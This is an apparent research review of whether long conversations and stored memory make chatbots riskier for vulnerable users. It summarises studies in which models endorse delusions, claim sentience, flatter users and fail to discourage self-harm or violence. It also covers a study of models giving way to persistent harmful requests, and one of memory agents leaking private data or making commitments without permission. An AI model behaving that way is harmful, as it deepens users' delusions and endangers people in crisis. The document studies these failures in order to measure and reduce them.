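The OpenAI and MIT trial contains hints of both directions. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 is no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Those who used it for longer tended to have a larger fall in socialising (−0.22). Time spent with ChatGPT accounted for about 5% of the variation between participants in how their socialising changed (the square of −0.22).

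Participants who had socialised least at the start nevertheless tended to improve a little. Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as one explanation. People who score unusually low once tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between. Researchers who recruited lonely people and gave them a chatbot would probably see some improvement for this reason alone, and without a comparison group they might attribute it to the chatbot.

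Following people for longer has not settled whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and the results depended on the measure used. When a single question measured emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted a later increase in chatbot use, but the reverse link was not significant.

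Stanford HAI's article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, about research by Zhang and Zhao, warns of a vicious circle in which people with small social networks turn to intense use of an AI companion, which leaves them with even less human contact. The main direction of influence in such a loop could change over time. For example, distress might explain most of the use in the first month, but by the sixth month the use might explain most of the distress.

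The direction of causation matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to limit people's hours. If distress drives heavy use, a daily cap might prevent no harm, and it could cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. The direction matters less for deciding what safety tests should contain. Even when someone talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day because of a crisis, the chatbot is responding under heavy-use conditions, and a test without those conditions will miss whatever it does wrong in them. Leaving them out would be harmless only if the chatbot's responses made no difference to what happened to the person.

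### Heavy users and vulnerable users

Vulnerable users are not necessarily heavy users. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who also completed a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had a median of 101 conversations, compared with 106 for the others.

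The groups differed more in when they talked and what they talked about. On average, people with more symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the rest, and 5.7% of their conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1%. In conversations about health, ChatGPT recommended professional help to both groups at nearly the same rate, 17% and 16%.

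A company that looked for depressed users by picking out its busiest accounts would therefore miss most of them. The finding is limited because a count of conversations doesn't measure hours, and the questionnaire covers only the previous two weeks, while most of the histories go back more than a year. The pattern may also differ for other conditions. Someone in a manic episode, who sleeps little and has racing thoughts, might well send far more messages than usual.

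If vulnerable people are more likely to be heavy users, heavy use can look dangerous even if it isn't. Suppose that 5% of users are vulnerable and have 20 times the risk of severe harm that other users have, and that the amount of use doesn't affect anyone's risk. Suppose too that 5% of vulnerable users are heavy users, compared with 1% of everyone else. Vulnerable people then make up about 21% of heavy users but less than 5% of other users, so heavy users as a group have 2.6 times the risk of the rest.

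Researchers who ignored vulnerability would wrongly conclude from this that heavy use is dangerous. To avoid this error, they would have to compare heavy and light users separately among vulnerable people and among everyone else. In this example, they would find no difference in either group. None of the studies described above makes these separate comparisons for severe harm.

Medical history doesn't always reveal vulnerability either. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and raters suspected a first episode of a new illness in 45% of the 185 reports, although they often disagreed about which ones. Some people may have a vulnerability that nobody knew about before they began using a chatbot.

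### People who endanger others

Beliefs that grow over months of conversation can make some people dangerous to others, much as they can make people dangerous to themselves. Morrin describes a 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. In the months before, ChatGPT had appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him.

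Harm to others is rarer in the collections, described in five of the 185 reports, and the raters agreed poorly on which ones. In the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, including threats to kill staff at an AI company. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of these cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the user, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another. By either figure, the chatbots in these logs handled violent thoughts worse than suicidal ones.

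Someone who sets out to commit fraud, break into computers or build a weapon may need a chatbot for only an afternoon, or for one useful answer, and may then harm thousands of people. The danger probably depends more on their intentions and skills than on their hours of use.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, and some of those accounts ran long campaigns. But the reports describe selected cases and don't show how the risk of misuse varies with the amount of use. Companies also have more opportunities to catch a persistent account, so long campaigns would be over-represented among bans even if most misuse were brief. Bans could also understate heavy use, because someone who spreads one operation over 20 accounts will look like 20 light users.

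### How much of the harm heavy users could account for

Even a large difference in individual risk does not mean that heavy users account for most of the harm. Let *f* be the fraction of users who are heavy users, and let their risk of severe harm be *k* times the risk *r* of everyone else. Among *N* users there will be *fNkr* cases among heavy users and (1 − *f*)*Nr* among the rest. *N* and *r* cancel out, so the heavy users' share of all cases is

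*fk* / (*fk* + 1 − *f*).

The table gives this share for three sizes of the heavy-user group and three levels of risk.

| Heavy users as a fraction of all users | 5 times the risk | 20 times the risk | 100 times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

If heavy users are the top 1% and have 20 times the risk of other users, they account for only 17% of severe harm. To account for half, they would need about 100 times the risk of other users.

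Many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this pattern in the 1980s, and it is part of what epidemiologists call the prevention paradox. In one of his examples, the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome rises steeply with the mother's age, but mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall.

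The main objection to the first premise is that most severe harm may fall on people outside the heaviest users. If the top 1% of chatbot users have 20 times the risk of other users, the other 99% still suffer 83% of the severe harm. A company that moved all its testing to very long conversations would then neglect most of the people its product harms.

The force of the objection depends on *k*, which nobody has measured. Collections of cases can't supply it by themselves. If heavy users make up a share *s* of all cases, rearranging the formula gives

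*k* = *s*(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *s*)).

Suppose the 185 reports, 22.7% of which mention intensive use, were a fair sample of all severe harm. If 1% of chatbot users were "intensive" in the raters' sense, *k* would be about 29. If 10% were, it would be less than 3. The raters' judgement doesn't correspond to any measure in a usage log, so there is no way to tell which percentage is closer to the true one. To move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes", Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate transcripts which researchers can link to health records.

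If every message carried the same small risk, heavy users' share of the harm would equal their share of the messages. If the top 1% sent 20% of all messages, they would suffer about 20% of the harm, which corresponds to a *k* of about 25. A share well above 20% would suggest a cause besides volume. The chatbot's responses might get worse, heavy users might be more vulnerable, or the effects of messages might build up in the same person.

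Rose's argument also depends on light users facing some risk, just as mothers of every age have some chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But if a delusion takes weeks of daily conversation to develop, someone who asks a chatbot five questions a week may face almost no risk, and heavy users would account for nearly all such cases, even if there are few heavy users. A person in crisis, however, could be harmed by the answer to a single question about a lethal dose. Severe harm includes both kinds of case, so the first premise may be true of delusions but false of some suicides.

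## How a long conversation changes a model's behaviour

If a chatbot fails more often at message 200 than at message 2, there are three possible explanations, which all look the same in a usage log. The model may respond worse to the same request when a long history precedes it. Users may write more difficult messages as a conversation goes on, because they have become more distressed or more convinced of something false. Or the people who stay for 200 messages may have been different from other users from the start.

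A made-up example shows how much the last explanation could account for. Suppose 90 people with everyday questions each leave after ten messages, while ten people in crisis each stay for 200. The model fails on 1% of its responses to the first group and 5% of its responses to the second, however long they talk. At the fifth message all 100 people are still there, so the failure rate is 1.4%. By message 150 only the people in crisis are left, so the rate is 5%, although neither the model nor any user has changed.

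The explanations call for different tests. If only the users or their messages differ, a company could collect messages from late in real conversations and test the model on them with little of the earlier conversation included. If the model itself changes, the test has to include the long history and keep everything else the same as in a test without it.

### The effect of what users write

Some of what looks like a gradual change in the model is a reaction to the latest message. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates their usual assistant manner from other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost. Other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual manner when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical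 discussions about AI.

The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience tended to move it away from the assistant manner. Models further from that manner were moderately more likely to answer a harmful question that came next.

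These results favour the idea that users' messages change, but they cover only 15 turns. The earlier conversation also partly shapes the latest message, since a user who has received encouragement may disclose more.

### Three ways that earlier text could affect a response

Researchers have proposed three ways in which the earlier turns in a model's input could make its next response worse.

One reason a model's behaviour changes over a long conversation is that it continues the pattern of its own earlier replies. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and most texts are consistent. If a transcript contains forty replies praising the user's theory, more praise is a likely continuation. Safety training makes other responses more likely, but it has to outweigh the pattern in the transcript.

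Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this pattern in the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm. They labelled every message that endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each such message raises the odds of more, by an amount that fades over time. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies, but that effect halved in about half a reply. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker immediate effect on its later replies, but that effect took 2.5 replies to halve. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's earlier replies had the largest influence on its later ones. They raised the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold in about a quarter of its messages.

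With a half-life of 2.5 replies, only about 6% of a message's influence remains after ten replies. New delusional messages arrive before the old ones have faded, so their combined influence lasts, but it levels off. If the chatbot endorses delusions at a steady rate, then by these estimates the pressure on its 300th reply is almost the same as on its 30th. An effect that keeps growing over hundreds of messages would need some other cause.

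The logs can't prove that the chatbot's earlier replies caused the later ones. A change in the user's mood or in the subject could also produce a run of delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues studied logs because an experiment to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

A second proposal is that instructions lose influence as text accumulates. Companies usually start the conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. A 500-word system prompt makes up a third of the text when the conversation itself is 1,000 words long, but only 0.5% when the conversation is 100,000 words long. A process called attention determines how much weight a model gives each part of the text, and the system prompt may receive less weight as the rest grows. But a model can learn to give a short passage a lot of weight, so this is not inevitable.

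*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which a model drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They hypothesized that loss of attention caused the drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) adds that the model was Llama 2 70B talking to itself, so the result may not apply to current models talking to people.

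Instructions can also lose influence without making a model more dangerous. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers told three models to be cold or sarcastic and followed them for 100 turns. The cold versions became warmer and more humanlike, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, so both moved back towards the models' default behaviour. This kind of change is a safety problem only if the instructions were safer than the default, as some are. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt used on its website had largely dealt with this. If those instructions lost influence in a long conversation, the problem could return.

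The best test of this proposal is to repeat the instruction late in the conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) did this with 23 models from ten organisations, using transcripts of long coding sessions. Some models drifted from their usual assistant manner almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the manner, but compaction, which replaces older text with a summary to save space, did not reliably restore it. The reminder's success shows that the models could still follow the instruction, but lost attention may not have caused the drift, because a fresh instruction might also override a pattern of earlier replies. The study measured manner and self-description rather than harm to a user.

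The third proposal is that unsupported premises build up over a long conversation. Suppose a user mentions some odd coincidences and the chatbot suggests keeping a list. Thirty messages later the list has become "our data", and after another thirty the user asks what the data imply. Each reply may be a reasonable answer to the message before it, yet by the end the user and the chatbot are relying on an assumption that nobody has checked. Unlike a habit of agreeing, this could mislead even a model that has never flattered the user, because the question now contains the false premise.

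Researchers have tested this less than the other two. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, reports a pilot with nine simulated users in 12-turn conversations. Each user talked to a model with regular prompts to return to the facts, with a single safety instruction at the start, and with no intervention. The pilot compares remedies, but a direct test would need to vary the number of unsupported premises while keeping the conversation length constant, which the pilot doesn't do.

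### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of the effect of conversation length. The test uses 589 unique excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the 19 people's chat logs. The tested model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next response. The researchers then discard that response and return to the original transcript for the user's next message, so every model responds to the same histories.

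A model judge, GPT-5.1, scores each response for a particular behaviour, using the scale and thresholds from the earlier study of those logs. There are 16 behaviours in five categories. Sycophancy includes telling users that their ideas have grand significance, and delusional behaviour includes endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. Relationship behaviour covers expressions of romantic interest, friendship and unique connection. The other two categories are facilitating harm and discouraging harm, and a high score is good for the latter.

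The table shows how often each of three behaviours appeared, as a percentage of scored responses, for five of the tested models and for the chatbots in the original transcripts.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
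| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

The rates for the original chatbots are high partly because the researchers picked excerpts that clearly showed the behaviour. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed much less of it when the researchers ran it again. Some of that drop is to be expected after selecting extreme cases. The products people used may also have had system prompts or stored memories that the test left out.

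Newer models were not always better. Across the delusional category, GPT-4o had a rate of 50.3%, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a rate of 15.6%, mostly from discussing metaphysical themes rather than endorsing delusions.

### What happened when the histories grew longer

Moore, Mock and colleagues then added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt, for GPT-5.4 only. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant responses with no added messages and in 41.1% with 350.

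A longer excerpt from a harmful conversation contains more harmful replies as well as more text, so the model might simply have been copying them. To separate the two, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

*y* = *a* + *b* × (added messages / 100) + *c* × (share of earlier replies showing the behaviour / 10%).

Here *y* is the chance that the next response shows the behaviour. The coefficient *b* compares two histories with the same share of earlier replies showing the behaviour, one of them 100 messages longer. The extra 100 messages raised the chance of relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and of delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered the chance of discouraging harm by about 4. They had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

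At least in GPT-5.4, a longer history made the model more intimate and more inclined to accept strange claims, but not more sycophantic. This is notable because critics often describe sycophancy as the cause of delusional spirals.

The control rules out only the simplest form of copying. It counts earlier replies that showed the same behaviour, so it misses any influence from other behaviours. If a history full of flattery made the model more likely to claim sentience, the estimated effect of length would include some of that influence. The control also leaves out the user's messages. The added text came from people having delusional episodes, and Moore, Mock and colleagues did not add 350 messages about cooking or homework for comparison. Their result measures the effect of more text from a harmful conversation, and an ordinary history of the same length might have had less effect or none.

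The 41.1% also comes from a smaller set of excerpts than the 30.0%, because excerpts from near the start of a conversation don't have 350 earlier messages to add, and the researchers dropped them at that length. Conversations that run that long may be harder throughout, which is the same selection problem the experiment was designed to avoid. The researchers checked for it by keeping the set of excerpts constant for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm, where all the excerpts come from six people.

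The other problem is that the model judge read the same long histories as GPT-5.4. If length makes a language model more accepting of strange claims, it might also affect the judge's scores, and the true rise could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Human raters could settle this by scoring a sample of responses at each length.

Even taken at face value, the effect of length is smaller than the difference between models. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was almost 35 points below GPT-4o's. At 4 points per 100 added messages, GPT-5.4 would need nearly 900 to reach the rate that GPT-4o showed with none. That is more than twice the longest history in the experiment, so the increase may not stay linear that far. The short excerpts were enough to show that GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-4o, but not how much GPT-5.4's failure rate would rise in longer conversations.

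### Models that improve with a longer history

A longer history also gives a model more information about the user. A single question about whether life is a simulation could come from a philosophy student, but fifty messages about glitches and secret signals make it easier to recognise that the person may be ill. More context could improve the response of a model trained to look for such signs.

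In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found this in two of five models. A researcher played a depressed, withdrawn man named Lee in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, during which Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. The team then gave five models the same 12 test messages with none of that conversation, with its first 50 turns, or with all 116. Human raters scored each response's risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written it.

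GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. With no history it denied being conscious, but with the full history it described itself as an emergent mind that the conversation had created. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest risk score with no history, at 1.65, and its score's increase was not quite statistically significant.

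In contrast, GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 over the first 50 turns, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. When Lee asked for experiments to test the simulation, GPT-5.2 offered some if it had no conversation history. After 50 turns, it refused and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history. In a few of the full-history responses, it accepted parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on them.

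The study used one story and nearly always one response per message and condition, so the exact scores are uncertain. The direction of the effect is more reliable because every model received the same history. The study shows that a long conversation does not make all models worse, and that a test without history can also make a model look less safe than it is.

This seems to conflict with the result for GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.2, but the two studies made different comparisons. Nicholls and colleagues started with no conversation history, and almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement came in the first 50 turns. Most excerpts in DelusionEval already contained some context before the researchers added more. The first few dozen messages may supply most of the warning signs, while later ones mainly add pressure to go along with the user. The small decline in Claude's safety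 score between 50 and 116 turns would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested one model at enough lengths, with human raters, to confirm it.

Models differ widely in how soon they recognise the warning signs. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages came from an invented user whose mildly odd experiences developed into psychotic ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the situation in clinical terms on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did, although they offered more emotional support as the user got worse.

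Because the script was fixed, differences between models can't come from differences between users. The effect of length still can't be separated from the effect of the user's worsening state, since day 22 was both later and more alarming than day 3. Recognising the problem also didn't guarantee a protective response. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical view by day 21, but it never advised the user to take a break from chatbots. Claude Opus 4.5 gave that advice on 23 of the 30 days.

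### Long conversations with persistent adversaries

A person may also keep pressing a harmful request that the model should refuse. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) measured how well models keep refusing under this pressure. The study used three open models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played the user, and an automated classifier labelled every response as safe or unsafe.

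Between 85% and 100% of first responses were safe, depending on the model and request. That range fell to 38–61% by the sixth response and to 15–44% by the 51st. On average across the six combinations of model and request, the share of safe responses fell by about 47 percentage points by the sixth response and by another 19 by the 51st. A test of a dozen turns would therefore have shown more than two thirds of the decline.

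The classifier rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly safe over the same period, so more openly harmful requests can't explain the fall. But a mildly worded follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis say they did not isolate the effect of length, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier concessions all grew together. Two requests and three fairly small models are also too few to give a general rate. Users like Allan Brooks are not trying to wear down a refusal, so the figures provide little information about them.

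### OpenAI's statements and the models of late 2026

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, which *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, a news report from that autumn, also mentions. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* suggested that users start a new chat with memory switched off to see how the chatbot responds without the earlier exchanges. This is an informal version of the experiment that varies only the history. Brooks did something similar when he recovered with Gemini's help, but he changed both the history and the model, so his case can't show which made the difference.

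Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models had "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". It had built a new set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing ones in which the model was likely to fail. In an accompanying chart comparing models on conversations in which the user asks how to commit suicide or self-harm, OpenAI describes the October version of GPT-5 as both safer and more stable as conversations get longer.

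This is substantial evidence of improvement, because the cases were deliberately hard and tested the weakness OpenAI had admitted. But the text of the announcement doesn't include a definition of "reliability" or the number of turns that counted as long. If 95% is the chance that the response to a single hard request is acceptable, and failures are independent, a conversation with ten such requests has a 40% chance of at least one failure. If 95% is the share of whole conversations without a failure, that chance is 5%. An explicit request for instructions is also easier to recognise than a delusion that develops over weeks.

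In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios testing multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The 30-point gain between models is much larger than the change Moore, Mock and colleagues measured when they added hundreds of messages, although the two tests score different things.

For the models of late 2026, the companies' summaries compare each model with its predecessor rather than its late responses with its early ones. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5, from July, behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, though its responses were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the conversation was about reducing harm. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader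 context rather than from an explicit request. Recognising such danger is also what helped GPT-5.2 after 50 turns of Lee's story. A model could improve on its predecessor in this way at every conversation length and still do worse at message 400 than at message 20, as GPT-5.4 did.

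## How memory carries risk from one session to the next

Starting a new conversation removes the old messages from the model's input, but not what the product has stored about the user. The second premise therefore needs a separate test of whether responses to the same request, from the same model, get worse when the product adds notes from earlier conversations.

### What a product stores and what the model receives

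ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes saved during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how, a year later, the company added a background process that compiles a description of the user from many past chats, and then built a new memory system on that process in 2026. The new system also updates notes as time passes, so a note about a planned trip to Singapore is changed to the past tense once the trip is over.

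ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for stored context only when that is likely to improve a response. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary is incomplete. There is no separate limit on how much chat history it can refer to, so someone with two years of daily conversations gives it far more material than a new user.

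Whatever the product selects reaches the model as text. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the product puts all the stored notes into the system prompt and the user's question follows. Someone who opens a new conversation and types "Should I quit my job?" sees only those words, but the model may also receive a note that this person believes their colleagues are watching them.

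Users request few of these saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of them from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people. Only 4% followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", though this search may have missed requests worded differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, just under 5%, among 7,051 memory updates. In the first study, 52% of memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and 35% of participants had health information stored.

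A note can also differ from what the user said. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The claim sometimes appeared in the stored notes with more certainty than the user had expressed, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a comparison of companion and assistant systems, found that some of these systems also store their own conclusions about the user and the relationship.

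### Why a fresh account can't show the effect

Let *F*(*M*, *q*) be the chance of a harmful response to question *q* when the stored notes are *M*. A new account has no notes, so a test on new accounts measures *F*(∅, *q*), where ∅ is an empty memory. More questions make this estimate more precise but can't show how *F* changes as notes build up. The same is true of a test that sends prompts directly to the model through the API, unless the tester supplies notes.

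In part of the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. They received no parental alerts. That is a serious failure whatever happens on older accounts, but it can't show how ChatGPT treats a teenager with a year of stored history. That history might make ChatGPT either more alert to danger or more indulgent.

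Testers could use an account for several weeks before testing it, but the notes would depend on what they happened to discuss. The experiment is easier to control if testers give the model prepared notes and compare its responses with and without them.

### How notes from earlier chats increase sycophancy

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used notes based on real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked the study's chatbot an average of about 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In every case, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

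Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that conversation. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
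| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the user's information. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly, so memory does not make every model more sycophantic.

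Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues found another reason in *Recalling Too Well* (2026). They generated short conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from that conversation. They measured how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer after answering correctly without any context.

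On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time with notes from three memory systems. On science and medical questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with notes. The rates may differ because a model treats a stored moral view as a preference to respect, whereas a scientific error is wrong whatever the user prefers.

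The main cause appears to be that the memory systems leave out the chatbot's corrections. If a user says that reading a partner's private messages is fine and the chatbot explains why it isn't, the memory note may record only the user's view. In one of the three systems, the switching rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%).

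When the simulated user accepted the criticism and retracted the belief, the rate in that system fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. People with delusions are less likely to accept a correction, so their notes may keep the belief without the chatbot's objections. Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the stored belief was correct, models that had first answered a moral question wrongly switched to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time.

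Without memory, a bad reply can affect only the rest of that conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a mistake stored in memory can shape responses in many later sessions, even when the user doesn't mention the subject.

### PersistBench

The highest published failure rates come from PersistBench, released in February 2026. Each of its 500 items pairs a question with between 4 and 16 invented notes about a user. Of these items, 200 test for leakage, where notes about one part of someone's life distort an answer about another. Another 200 test for memory-induced sycophancy, where the question calls for a neutral answer but a note about the user's beliefs may pull the response towards their view. The remaining 100 check that the model uses notes when they are helpful. An AI model scores the responses.

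Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, with 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy. Three models failed every sycophancy item.

These rates are high partly because of the scoring. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy item three times, and failed the item if any response was bad. With one response per item, the medians are about 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy. The stricter rule makes sense for someone who asks similar questions repeatedly, but the single-response rates are easier to compare with other tests.

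The published rates describe items that the researchers selected because models fail on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote pairs of notes and questions, and a search program kept developing the pairs that made three target models fail most clearly. The researchers then tried the best candidates on three other models, and human reviewers discarded any that seemed unnatural. This process cut 875 leakage candidates and 660 sycophancy candidates to 200 of each.

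Pulipaka and colleagues consider the sycophancy items close to realistic use and a rough guide to the risk in deployment. But the same kind of search produced both sets of items, and it doesn't measure how often real users ask such questions. If one message in 50 resembled a sycophancy item and the model failed on 87% of those, memory would make 1.7% of all responses sycophantic. Someone who sends 26 messages a week would receive one sycophantic response about every two weeks, while someone who sends 700 would receive about 12 a week.

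Two control experiments show that the notes contribute to the failures. When the researchers removed the notes, the average sycophancy failure rate in five models fell to about 30%. In a smaller test, they replaced each item's notes with notes from other items. Sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%, and the highest leakage rate fell from 59.5% to 20%. The swapped items resemble a user asking about something unrelated to their notes. Real users return to the same concerns, so their questions would match their notes more often. But most of their questions are probably less likely to invite sycophancy than those in the benchmark.

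Supplying fewer notes can reduce some failures but make others more common. When the researchers included only notes that closely resembled the question, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%.

### Probing frozen copies of a growing memory

PersistBench tests a fixed set of notes, but the memory an assistant keeps about a heavy user continues to grow. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether AI agents become less safe as their memory grows. Most of the agents handled office correspondence, and violations included revealing private information and making commitments without permission.

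Counting violations over time can be a misleading measure of the risk that memory adds. When the researchers ran agents through a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose both for an agent with memory and for one without. The emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so the tasks were changing at the same time as the memory.

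To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues used 40 fixed test requests (probes). After every 200 interactions, they froze a copy of the agent's memory and ran all 40 probes on the copy, without saving the probes or responses. They also ran the probes on an agent with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent with memory responded unsafely, the one without memory responded safely, and the unsafe content matched something retrieved from memory.

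Counting violations over time compares *F*(*M*₁, *q*₁) with *F*(*M*₂, *q*₂), where both the memory and the questions have changed. Asking the frozen copies the same questions compares *F*(*M*₁, *q*) with *F*(*M*₂, *q*), so only the memory differs. Asking the agent without memory those questions gives *F*(∅, *q*), which shows how many violations would have happened anyway.

The researchers tested eight memory designs. On simulated correspondence from a medical practice and a university registrar, designs that searched widely through old material reached memory-induced violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that favoured recent material stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron emails were lower but also rose as memory grew. Most of the rise remained when the researchers shuffled the earlier interactions, so the increase came mainly from what the memory contained.

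Like PersistBench, this study used difficult items. Its main probes were harmless requests that had already led at least one memory design to a violation in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend, but at lower rates. The model judge also flagged too many violations. In a sample of responses, it marked 161 violations as memory-induced, but a human check confirmed only 81.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these false alarms raise the rate equally at every memory size, so they can't create the upward trend. But in one of their examples, the judge wrongly marked an agent as having mentioned a patient whose name appeared only in the retrieved notes. With a larger memory, an agent may retrieve more notes about the wrong people, giving the judge more chances to make this mistake, so false alarms could contribute to the trend.

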